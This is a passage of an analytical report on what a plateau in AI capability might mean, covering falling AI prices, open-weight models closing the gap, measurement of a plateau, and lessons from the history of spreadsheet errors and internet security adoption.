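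In a plateau, competition would be the first of these to run out, because it lowers prices by reducing suppliers' profit margins. Once those margins are gone, prices can fall only as fast as costs.

Algorithmic efficiency gains could slow because much of the progress comes from the same research that advances the frontier. For example, developers offer strong performance cheaply through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this link by making capability and efficiency both depend on a single level of technology, so both would stop improving if that level stopped rising. The link could be looser in practice, since a laboratory that has stopped trying to build a better model can still look for cheaper ways to run the one it has.

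Prices also fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that they fell 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across levels of performance. The price of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. In a plateau, no new top levels would appear, so all prices would eventually fall more slowly.

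The table shows what a $100 task would cost after three years under different assumptions. The second row assumes that the quarterly fall in cost slows evenly over the first two years and then stays constant.

| How the price falls | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | about 4.5 cents |
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years | about 8 cents |
| 10-fold a year | 10 cents |
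| 5-fold a year | 80 cents |
| 30% a year, from cheaper hardware alone | $34 |

The fall in cost slows with age, but this makes little difference over three years because the first year's fall is so steep. The cost would fall far less if cheaper hardware were the only remaining source of progress, but the task would still cost less than $3 after ten years.

Demand for AI could hold prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. But supply is also growing quickly, and a plateau might free some of the chips that developers now use for training. For the later years of a plateau, it seems a better guess that prices will fall between 1.4-fold (the hardware rate) and 4.7-fold a year than 13-fold.

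There is also a limit to what cheap AI can achieve. Tadepalli distinguishes between the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, α, and how much work it gets done per unit of computing. If AI labour became unlimited, the tasks that only people can do would still hold back the rest. In Tadepalli's model, the most research a fixed group of people could then produce, as a multiple of what they would produce without AI, is

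(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, an unlimited amount of AI that could do a quarter of the tasks would roughly double output. If the AI could do half of the tasks, output would rise about sixfold. These figures apply only to AI research, but a hospital or law firm would face the same kind of limit on its output. Organisations would get closer to the limit as AI gets cheaper, but raising it would take AI that could do more of the tasks.

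### Open-weight and small models catch up

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and in visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

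| Comparison with the frontier | Lag | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general capability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Models that run on a consumer graphics chip | a year or less | August 2025 |

If open-weight models kept following the frontier's path with the same delay, they would catch up four to seven months into a plateau. They could take longer, because whatever stopped the frontier might slow them too. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. At six points a year, open-weight developers would need 16 months to close an eight-point gap, still a small part of a decade.

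This assumes that companies keep publishing their best weights, which they might stop doing if their models no longer went out of date within months. The gap has also narrowed unevenly. It closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The figure for consumer hardware is more than a year old. It covers open models small enough to run on a single graphics chip of the kind used in gaming computers. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI reports that the lag was a year or less on four measures. But small models may eventually reach a limit. Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, seemed to stop improving at an error rate of about 40% on GPQA Diamond. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a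 time, did better, but they often need more memory than a home computer has.

Training a model to a fixed standard also gets cheaper, so more organisations could build their own. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that, by 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 97.7% less computing because algorithms had improved. If a similar trend held during a plateau, frontier companies would gradually lose control over who could use the best models, and could no longer keep them from people who wanted to misuse them.

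### How flat is a plateau?

A rise of six ECI points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, would feel slow today, yet it would add 60 points over a decade. That is almost twice the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 126, and GPT-5.5, at 158. "Roughly constant" therefore has to mean a much slower rise. One workable convention would be a limit of 1.4 points a year, so that a decade would add no more than one year of progress at the pace of 2025 and 2026.

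Such a slowdown would take time to recognise. Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put GPT-5 between 146 and 158 and GPT-5.5 between 155 and 166, so the ranges overlap even though their central estimates are eight points apart. A six-month pause would leave the frontier seven points below its recent trend, which could easily be mistaken for measurement error or a gap between releases. Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026 to make models easier to compare directly. Even so, a year or two of flat results would be more reliable evidence than one disappointing model.

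Flat results can also come from a test that has become too easy. Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti, in *The Declining Cost of Intelligence*, examined 209 models released up to April 2026 and found that the best were approaching the maximum score on GPQA. Stanford HAI reports that models now take only months to master tests that the designers expected to stay difficult for years. METR's time-horizon measurements have a similar problem above 16 hours. Evidence of a plateau would have to come from tests with many problems that the best models still fail.

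Spending also affects scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A score could therefore rise because the budget grew, or stay flat because it shrank. Testers could avoid this by giving each new model the same tools and amount of computing. A fixed sum of money would not work, because it buys more computing every year.

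Testers could then run a second series on the same models, letting anyone use any tools and any budget to get the best possible result. The first series would show whether the models had stopped improving, and the difference between the two would show how much had been gained from everything other than the model. Goemans and colleagues call for measuring this difference. They add that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. The answer could change every year of a plateau as computing became cheaper and scaffolds spread.

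## What did the spread of spreadsheets show about errors and controls?

Spreadsheet use grew for decades while the software's basic function hardly changed, so its history is a useful guide to a plateau in AI. A user types numbers and formulas into a grid of cells, and whenever a number changes, the program recalculates every cell that depends on it. By 1987, auditors were finding errors in firms' spreadsheets. In the mid-2000s, most firms still had few controls on spreadsheets, and nobody has shown that errors became rarer afterwards.

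### From VisiCalc to Excel

Before spreadsheet software, accounting clerks used paper ledgers, where changing one figure could mean hours of erasing and rewriting. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* recounts how Dan Bricklin, a Harvard Business School student, watched a lecturer erase and rewrite figures on a blackboard in 1978 and decided that a computer should do it instead. He and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, which went on sale on October 17, 1979. Its publisher shipped 1,293 copies by the end of that month, according to Jennings's *VisiCalc 1979*. *A Brief History of Spreadsheets* puts its lifetime sales at about a million copies.

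Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983 and was outselling VisiCalc by October. Lotus sold $53 million of it in the company's first year (Tweney, *Jan. 26, 1983*). Microsoft brought Excel to the PC in 1987 and overtook Lotus in the early 1990s. The newer programs added charts, a graphical interface and macros (small programs that repeat a series of steps), but kept the grid of formulas. *Major Markets*, a history of competition in software, finds that the typical price a vendor received fell by more than 80% between 1988 and 1997, to about $50.

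Nobody counted spreadsheet users every year, so the best guide to their early spread is computer use at work. The share of American workers who used a computer keyboard rose from a quarter in 1984 to nearly half in 1993, according to the NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*. The log-odds of use rose by about 0.11 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate for generative AI among American workers. Growth slowed sharply after 1993. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) reported that 55.5% of workers used a computer at work and 64.2% of those used spreadsheets or databases, or about 36% of all workers, 24 years after VisiCalc's release. Generative AI passed that level within three years of ChatGPT's release, though it had the advantage that its users already had computers.

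### Bookkeepers and accountants

In a popular account of how spreadsheets affected jobs, which the BBC takes from the podcast Planet Money, the United States lost 400,000 accounting clerks after 1980 and gained 600,000 accountants. Official statistics show the same pattern with different numbers. Between 1983 and 1999, the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell 14%, from 1.97 million to 1.69 million, while total employment grew 32%. The number of accountants and auditors rose 50%, from 1.11 million to 1.66 million, and the number of financial managers more than doubled, from 357,000 to 753,000.

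The usual explanation, which is plausible, is that cheaper calculation raised demand for people who decide what to calculate. These figures are weak evidence for it because they include no comparison group of firms or countries without spreadsheets. During the same years, accounting software and databases also took over much routine bookkeeping, and the economy produced more transactions to record.

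The timing also gives the explanation little support. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which counts only full-time employees, shows bookkeeping clerks falling by 41% between 2000 and 2019, from 1.11 million to 657,000. The drop was much steeper than in the years when spreadsheets were new. It could be a delayed effect of spreadsheets, or later software could have caused it. Neither cause would lead us to expect the rise that followed, to 890,000 in 2025.

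Even the number of clerks depends on the definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reports 1.61 million jobs in 2024, more than twice FRED's figure of 778,000 full-time employees for that year, and projects a 6% fall by 2034. The safest conclusion is that clerical bookkeeping shrank slowly over decades and that the spreadsheet was one of several causes.

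### How common are errors?

Jennings observes that anyone who types a formula is writing a program, though most users would never call it that. Spreadsheets therefore turned millions of office workers into programmers, few of whom had any training in testing.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. In such experiments, researchers typically set a word problem with a known answer so they can count every mistake. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. Professional programmers make errors at a similar rate, with averages between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines in four large collections of code inspections from industry.

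An error rate of a few per cent per cell can make a spreadsheet's final result unreliable, because cells often depend on earlier cells. If each cell has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, a chain of n cells is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a chain of 100 cells is entirely correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Cells with an error | Chance that a chain of 25 cells is correct | Chance that a chain of 100 cells is correct |
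|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 1.8% | 64% | 16% |
| 3.9% | 37% | 2% |

Real spreadsheets are easily long enough for this to matter. Panko cites a study of 9,120 spreadsheets from the legal proceedings against Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. They held more than 20 million formulas, an average of over 2,200 each.

Auditors find errors in most of the working spreadsheets they examine. Panko lists 85 that auditors inspected closely, mostly for several days each, and 94% contained errors. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, found errors in 47 of 50 spreadsheets, also 94%. They trained students and recent graduates as auditors, who used two commercial checking programs and then read the remaining formulas by eye. The auditors spent just over three hours on each spreadsheet on average and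 could not ask the builders what a formula was for. They judged 1.79% of 270,722 formulas to be wrong.

Those wrong cells came from only 483 separate mistakes, because users had copied formulas, spreading each mistake to ten cells on average. This violates the assumption that errors are independent and makes 1.79% hard to compare with the laboratory figure. Counting each mistake and each copied formula only once roughly corrects for this. The median spreadsheet with errors had seven mistakes, and the median spreadsheet had 105 or 193 unique formulas, depending on the program used to count them. That suggests an error rate of 4% to 7% per original formula, at least as high as in the laboratory.

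More than a third of the 483 mistakes were "hard-coding", in which someone types a number into a formula that should refer to another cell. A hard-coded tax rate, for example, gives the right answer until the rate changes, so many of these spreadsheets may have been correct when audited but wrong a year later.

### How far can the counts be trusted?

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) is the most thorough criticism of the earlier figures. It examined a previous version of Panko's compilation, which reported errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets and in 5.2% of cells. Three of the compilation's seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information on what counted as an error.

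More seriously, the 5.2% average depends heavily on one study of financial models, which supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets. Auditors in that study counted the "issues" they raised with developers, which concerned 6.9% of formulas in first drafts. The developers then revised each model six times on average. The average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3%. Powell and colleagues still think errors are common, but they argue that nobody had grounds for a reliable number because the studies differed in their definitions, methods and choice of spreadsheets. Their own sample wasn't random either.

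It is much harder to say how many of the errors matter. Powell and colleagues found almost no research on the effects of errors, and the few results conflict. One audit of three large workbooks found errors in 3% of cells but no result wrong enough to do the company serious harm. Professional auditors told Panko that around 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. But the accounting firm Coopers and Lybrand examined 23 spreadsheets and found that 91% had a final figure wrong by at least 5%. Selection may explain part of the gap, since firms are more likely to pay for audits of large, complicated spreadsheets than of small, simple ones.

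The evidence gives some confidence that most large spreadsheets contain at least one mistake, and that a small but unknown share contain a mistake that could change a decision.

### Why checking finds so few of them

People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than a thousand participants, people who inspected a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. If one inspection removes 60% of errors, an error rate of 3.9% per cell falls to about 1.6%, and a chain of 100 cells is correct only about 21% of the time. Three independent inspections would raise that to 78%.

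In practice, separate inspections are likely to miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In one experiment with experienced developers, three of the 14 planted errors were each found by fewer than a tenth of the participants. Missing items are especially hard to spot, since the inspector has nothing to look at.

Checking software also raises false alarms. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, one of the two programs raised 62,719 warnings. Powell and colleagues report that 90% of them were false alarms and that the program still missed 64% of the wrong cells. It was far more useful for drawing maps of each sheet, which let auditors see where a formula broke the pattern. They found 44% of the mistakes that way.

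Users also don't know how often they are wrong. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, describes an experiment in which students estimated the chance that they had made an error in the spreadsheet they had just built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of the students had made an error. When the experimenters told the class this result and asked who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

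### How errors became losses

The costliest well-documented spreadsheet fraud took place at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe how a currency trader, John Rusnak, began losing money around 1997 and hid the losses until they reached $691.2 million. He entered pairs of fictitious options in the bank's trading system. One expired the same day, and the bank had no report that covered such options. The other stayed on the books as a false asset that offset his real losses. He persuaded the staff who confirmed trades that they could skip these pairs, because the two payments cancelled out and no cash moved.

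The spreadsheet mattered most in the bank's calculation of value-at-risk, an estimate of how much each trader might plausibly lose. Staff were supposed to collect the data independently, but Rusnak talked them into using data from his own computer, where he had altered it. The scheme worked because the person under supervision supplied the numbers for the check, and it needed no mistake in any formula. It ended when a supervisor noticed that nobody was confirming his trades.

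JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades in 2012. The BBC, drawing on the Financial Times, attributes part of the loss to a spreadsheet that divided a risk indicator by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the indicator came out at half its proper value. This made the trades look half as risky to the people who could have stopped them.

The same spreadsheet error can be accidental or fraudulent. Excel leaves a number out of a column total if someone has entered it as text. A British school lost £30,000 because its budget left out figures for this reason, according to a case that Powell and colleagues take from a public list of spreadsheet failures. Britain's tax authority found businesses deliberately entering numbers as text to lower their tax bills.

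Errors can also last because the result looks reasonable. Panko and Ordway mention the audit of a capital budget in which a fairly small percentage error would have amounted to several hundred million dollars. A small error in a budget doesn't stand out against last year's figures the way a large one does. When a firm models something new, such as buying a competitor, even a large error may go unnoticed, and if the purchase goes badly, managers can blame bad luck.

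These cases show how harm happens but not how often. Firms have good reasons to keep such mistakes quiet, and nobody knows how many spreadsheets gave the right answer over the same period.

### When did controls arrive?

Britain's tax authority was among the first to act on spreadsheet errors. By 1992 it was auditing the spreadsheets that small businesses used for their accounts, and in the late 1990s it built software to search them for errors and known tricks. It had an unusually strong incentive to check, because it lost money whenever an error understated a tax bill, and it also had the power to demand the files.

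At the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) symposium in Greenwich in July 2000, Panko said that researchers had shown only one technique to be effective, which was inspecting a spreadsheet cell by cell. He compared the usual practice of checking whether the results look reasonable to treating a cold with whiskey.

The first broad legal pressure came with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and other companies. The act requires senior executives to assess whether their company's controls on financial reporting work, and an outside auditor to examine that assessment. The auditing standard that followed covers all the information technology behind the reports, including spreadsheets. Fifteen years of research on spreadsheet errors had not produced such a rule, and spreadsheets came under this one as a side effect of Congress's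 response to fraud. In 2011, the year before JPMorgan's loss, the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued joint guidance on the risks of quantitative models in general.

| Control | Year | Years after VisiCalc | Years after Lotus 1-2-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax audits of spreadsheets | By 1992 | 13 | 9 |
| EuSpRIG symposium | 2000 | 21 | 17 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 2002 | 23 | 19 |
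| US bank guidance on model risk | 2011 | 32 | 28 |

The length of the lag depends on when wide use began. Sarbanes-Oxley came nine years after 1993, when nearly half of American workers used a computer, and nineteen years after 1983, when 1-2-3 became the standard business spreadsheet.

A written rule also took time to change what people did. In May 2005, Panko questioned an online audience of about 800 financial professionals. Almost 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in its financial reports, but only 16% said it tested nearly all of them. Panko and Ordway add that by "testing" most of these people meant looking the spreadsheet over, which is far less thorough than checking every cell.

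### Did errors become rarer?

The published audits cannot show whether controls reduced spreadsheet errors. In Panko's table from 2000, the share of spreadsheets with errors rises from 21% in a 1987 study to 91% in those from 1997 onwards. At least part of that rise probably comes from changes in method, because the later auditors looked harder and some of the earlier ones had reported only serious errors. Detecting a real trend would require auditing random samples with the same method before and after a control was introduced, and neither Panko's compilations nor the critical review includes such a study. Panko wrote in 2016 that few companies had taken up serious testing, so a large fall in error rates would be surprising.

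Experience alone seems to help only a little. Panko reports that error rates fall little after about six months of practice, and that experienced users inspect a spreadsheet faster than novices but find no more errors.

Some methods did reduce errors in experiments. When students built the same spreadsheet alone or in groups of three, the groups had errors in 1.0% of cells and the individuals in 4.6%. Only 27% of the groups' spreadsheets contained any error, compared with 86% of the individuals'. In another experiment, people who received short written advice on layout, formulas or testing made between 4.2 and 4.6 errors on average, while a control group made 6.4. Both experiments were small and used students, but they suggest that firms could have cut errors substantially without a better spreadsheet program.

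Firms probably did little testing because they had little sign of a problem. Panko and Ordway describe a vicious circle in which a firm that does not test its spreadsheets never learns its error rate, and so sees no need to test. Decades of stable technology gave people time to learn, but most got no feedback to learn from. The tax authority did get feedback, and it began auditing a decade before Sarbanes-Oxley.

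If controls on AI took as long to arrive as controls on spreadsheets did, counting from 1983, a ten-year plateau in AI capability that began now could end before they were in place. The lag may well be shorter, because AI is spreading about four times as fast as computers did and legislators have already passed some laws on it.

### Where the comparison fails

A spreadsheet always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so an error stays until someone fixes it and is then gone. A language model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so one successful test proves less. This variation can also help expose errors, because a user who gets two conflicting answers knows that at least one is wrong, whereas rerunning a faulty spreadsheet repeats the same wrong number.

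Anyone with the file can also read a spreadsheet's formulas. The students who audited 50 spreadsheets had never met the people who built them, yet they could point to the exact cell where a total left out a row. A language model has billions of parameters, which a bookkeeper cannot check the way they would check cells. A firm can examine the model's answers, but it cannot trace most of them back to a faulty step the way an auditor traces a sum.

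Spreadsheet errors come mostly from the people who build the spreadsheets, and each firm makes its own mistakes. An AI model can add errors that its users didn't make, and thousands of firms that rent the same model may get the same ones. The history of spreadsheet errors is therefore a poor guide to common-mode failures, in which one fault makes many systems fail together.

The main difference between spreadsheets and AI agents is that agents can act. JPMorgan's faulty indicator could do harm only through the people who read it and decided what to do, and any of them could have questioned it. An AI agent with permission to trade may act on an error before anyone can question it. Most firms in 2026 still use AI for drafts and advice, and for those uses the history of spreadsheets is a reasonably good comparison. It will become a weaker one as firms let agents take more actions.

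## What did the spread of the internet show about security?

Nearly nine in ten large American workplaces used the internet by the end of 2000, but security measures spread much more slowly. Encryption took about 22 years to reach most web traffic, and the system that directs traffic between networks is still only partly protected. Progress was fastest when one organisation changed a default setting, or removed a cost, for everyone else.

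### Connected by 2000, reorganised much later

The US National Science Foundation began opening the internet to commerce in 1992, according to the economists Greenstein and Prince. In *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002) measured how businesses were using it eight years later, based on a market research firm's survey of 86,879 American workplaces with at least 100 employees. After correcting for types of workplace under-represented in the survey, they estimated that 88.6% had at least basic access, for uses such as email and browsing. Only 12.6% used the internet to change how they worked, meaning they had at least two substantial projects, such as online purchasing or customer service.

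Deep use ranged from about 28% of corporate headquarters and financial holding companies to about 5% of passenger transport firms. Most of the leading industries had also led in computing twenty years earlier. The survey excluded small workplaces, so basic access was probably less common among businesses as a whole than among those surveyed.

The gap resembles today's gap in AI use, where most American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) offer an explanation for such gaps. They studied how large organisations moved from mainframes, the big central computers of the time, to networks of smaller machines. They call the work that users have to do before a new technology is useful to them "co-invention". For example, a firm might have to redesign its payroll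 system so that clerks could enter data on their own PCs while a shared computer kept the records.

The study covered more than half of America's large-scale computing users. It tested and rejected several popular explanations for the slow change, including dependence on one supplier and obstruction by computing departments. The evidence favoured another explanation, the cost of co-invention. No two large systems were exactly alike, so each organisation had to solve many of its problems itself, and off-the-shelf software could do little to lower the cost.

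Firms had to reorganise to get the most out of the internet, but attackers could try to reach them as soon as they connected. By 2000, many more workplaces had taken on that risk than had gained the benefits of reorganising.

### A network built for colleagues

The internet grew out of Arpanet, a research network that the US Defense Department started in 1969. Nobody managed the network as a whole, according to GAO (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Each university or agency handled the security of its own computers, often through researchers who did the job part-time. A "trusted host" feature let people move between listed computers without typing a password. This was convenient when the network had about 200 host computers in 1982, but by early 1989 it had more than 60,000.

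On the evening of November 2, 1988, a program now known as the Morris worm began copying itself between computers. It exploited two software flaws and the trusted-host feature, and it guessed passwords. By early morning it had infected thousands of machines. The usual figure of 6,000 is extrapolated from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's computers were infected. A Harvard researcher thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have.

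Programmers at Berkeley had posted fixes for both flaws by late the next day, but distributing them was harder. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no expert on site to choose between them. More than a month later, several software vendors had still not supplied fixes. One vendor explained that each flaw required about a dozen patches, one for every combination of computer and software version it sold.

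The Defense Department's research agency then formed the first Computer Emergency Response Team to give internet users a single place to take security problems, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. The agency formed the team in 1988, within two months of the worm but 19 years after Arpanet began.

### Microsoft changes its priorities

Microsoft built internet protocols into Windows 95, and millions of people went online with software designed mainly for features and convenience. Worms later attacked Microsoft's software. Code Red attacked its web server software in July 2001, Slammer its database software in January 2003, and Blaster Windows itself that August. Microsoft had published fixes for the flaws about a month before Code Red, six months before Slammer and 26 days before Blaster.

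In January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. In October 2003, the company began releasing its fixes on a fixed day each month so that customers could plan time to test and install them. A 2004 update to Windows XP turned on the firewall by default. The firewall blocked unwanted connections, which helped protect even people who were slow to install later fixes.

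### Encryption becomes normal

A web page passes through many computers on its way to the reader. Without encryption, whoever controls one of them can read or alter the page. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time, introduced encrypted web connections in the mid-1990s. Shops and banks used them for payments, but most other sites did not. By December 2015, only 39% of page loads worldwide used encryption, according to the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit organisation (ISRG, 2019).

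One obstacle was the certificate, a file that a site needs to prove its identity before a browser will set up an encrypted connection. Site owners usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it, but most of the benefit went to their visitors, who could not install it for them.

In December 2015, the Internet Security Research Group publicly launched Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free certificates and lets software install and renew them. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), who built the service, report that by January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates and had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted issuers combined. Let's Encrypt (2017) credits automation and doubts that it could have served nearly as many sites if every certificate had required manual work.

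According to SecurityWeek, 58% of page loads were encrypted in June 2017 and 81% in early 2020. Measured from December 2015, the log-odds of that share rose by about 0.45 a year, close to the rate at which American firms are now adopting AI. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% takes almost ten years, even when the fix is free and largely automatic.

In July 2018, Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave site owners a reason besides free certificates to switch to encryption. The two changes overlapped, so the growth figures cannot show how much each contributed.

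By 2020, 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome used encryption, and the share has barely changed since, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. Most of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private sites, such as those on office networks, for which certificates are still hard to get (Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026*). *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without encryption. Google scheduled this change for about thirty years after encrypted connections became available.

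### Routing is still only partly protected

The internet consists of separate networks that announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. The protocol for these announcements dates from 1989 and includes no way to check them (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025, *ru-RPKI-ready*). In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. Pakistan Telecom's internet provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the world, and YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for about two hours.

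Preventing this takes two steps. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which networks may announce it, and other networks check announcements against that record and reject those that don't match. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) notes that signing gives little protection unless other networks check. Checking also does nothing for addresses that have no signed record, so the first networks to take either step gained little.

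Engineers began work on the system in 2006, and the regional registries that hand out internet addresses began issuing its certificates in 2011. Signed records did not cover most routes under IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, until May 2024 (NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024)). Across both systems, 70.3% of address blocks had a valid signed route in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier (IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026)).

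Much of that jump came from China. Its national registry raised the share of the country's routes with signed records from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Outside China, coverage measured by IPv4 addresses rose by only about five percentage points in the year, slightly less than the year before.

Kentik also reports that North Korea has signed all of its routes and South Korea almost none, so technical sophistication is evidently not enough to get routes signed. An operator might hesitate because of the risk of an outage. During North Korea's rollout, a mistake in a signed record knocked the whole country offline.

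Checking internet routes works well where there is a record to check them against. IPinfo found that a typical valid route reaches about 600 of the routers that feed public monitoring projects, while a typical route that fails the check reaches only two. But these records only let networks check which network a route starts from. A newer kind of record helps them check the path it takes. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,136 networks that had published one by November 16, 2026, out of roughly 80,000 on the internet.

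| Security measure | Starting point | In place | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emergency response team | Arpanet, 1969 | 1988 | 19 years |
| Monthly fixes for Windows | Windows 95, 1995 | 2003 | 8 years |
| Encryption for most page loads | Encrypted web connections, about 1995 | 2017 | 22 years |
| Signed records for most IPv4 routes | First certificates, 2011 | 2024 | 13 years |

The first two lags are measured from when the technology arrived, and the other two from when the remedy arrived. The last lag would be 35 years if measured from the routing protocol's first version in 1989. Three of the four lags are longer than the decade in the plateau scenario.

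### Why didn't hospitals install a free fix?

On May 12, 2017, a worm called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files. Microsoft had released a free fix on March 14, 59 days earlier.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 had no reported infection, but many shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, though it received no reports of harm to patients. The damage could have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the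 worm that evening.

Old software was only part of the problem. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts in March and April asking trusts to install it.

The chair of a parliamentary committee, quoted by Professional Security, said some trusts held back from applying the fix because they feared it would disrupt other computers or medical equipment. The fear was reasonable, since a hospital cannot easily do without a scanner while someone works out why it has stopped. Some scanners also had Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturer could update them. The National Audit Office heard that support from these manufacturers was often poor. Trusts could have isolated such equipment from the rest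 of their network, but staff might then have had to move results by hand.

Large organisations had more to keep track of. About two thirds of the infected trusts had more staff than the median trust, and some told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership, although those inspections had not focused on computer security.

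Smart (2018), in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*, notes that NHS Digital could advise trusts but not instruct them. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed. The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on an alert.

Patching went much faster after the attack. By Sunday evening, two days later, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary fixes. By the following Wednesday, technicians had rebuilt and patched 95% of the infected practices. Much of the two-month delay must therefore have come from priorities and lack of authority, though the hardest cases, such as old scanners, could not have been fixed in a weekend.

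### Who could act, and who paid?

Even a hospital that weighed its own costs carefully might have delayed the fix. Suppose installing it lowers the chance of a damaging attack by p and costs c, including the risk of breaking something. An attack would cost the hospital L and everyone else E. The hospital gains by installing the fix only if pL > c, even though society gains whenever p(L + E) > c.

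Suppose p is 2%, L and E are £1 million each, and c is £30,000. Installing the fix would save the hospital an expected £20,000, which is less than the fix costs, so the hospital waits. But the expected saving to the hospital and everyone else combined is £40,000, so society would be better off if the hospital installed it. The 46 trusts that were disrupted without a reported infection give some idea of how large E can be. Website owners and network operators faced the same problem, since much of the benefit of a certificate or a signed route went to other people.

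Early defaults lasted because people came to depend on them. Users of trusted hosts got used to working without passwords, and scanner manufacturers built products around one version of Windows. Firms using AI agents are now choosing similar defaults when they decide which records an agent may open and what it may do without asking. Those permissions will be harder to tighten once other systems depend on them, so strict limits would be easier to set in the first years of a plateau than in the last.

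The quickest improvements came from organisations that could change a default or lower a cost for many others at once. Microsoft turned on a firewall for its users, Let's Encrypt made certificates free, and China's registry signed routes on behalf of its networks. AI companies that run their own models can similarly protect thousands of customers quickly with one change. A faulty change can also disrupt all of those customers, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did to Windows computers in July 2024.

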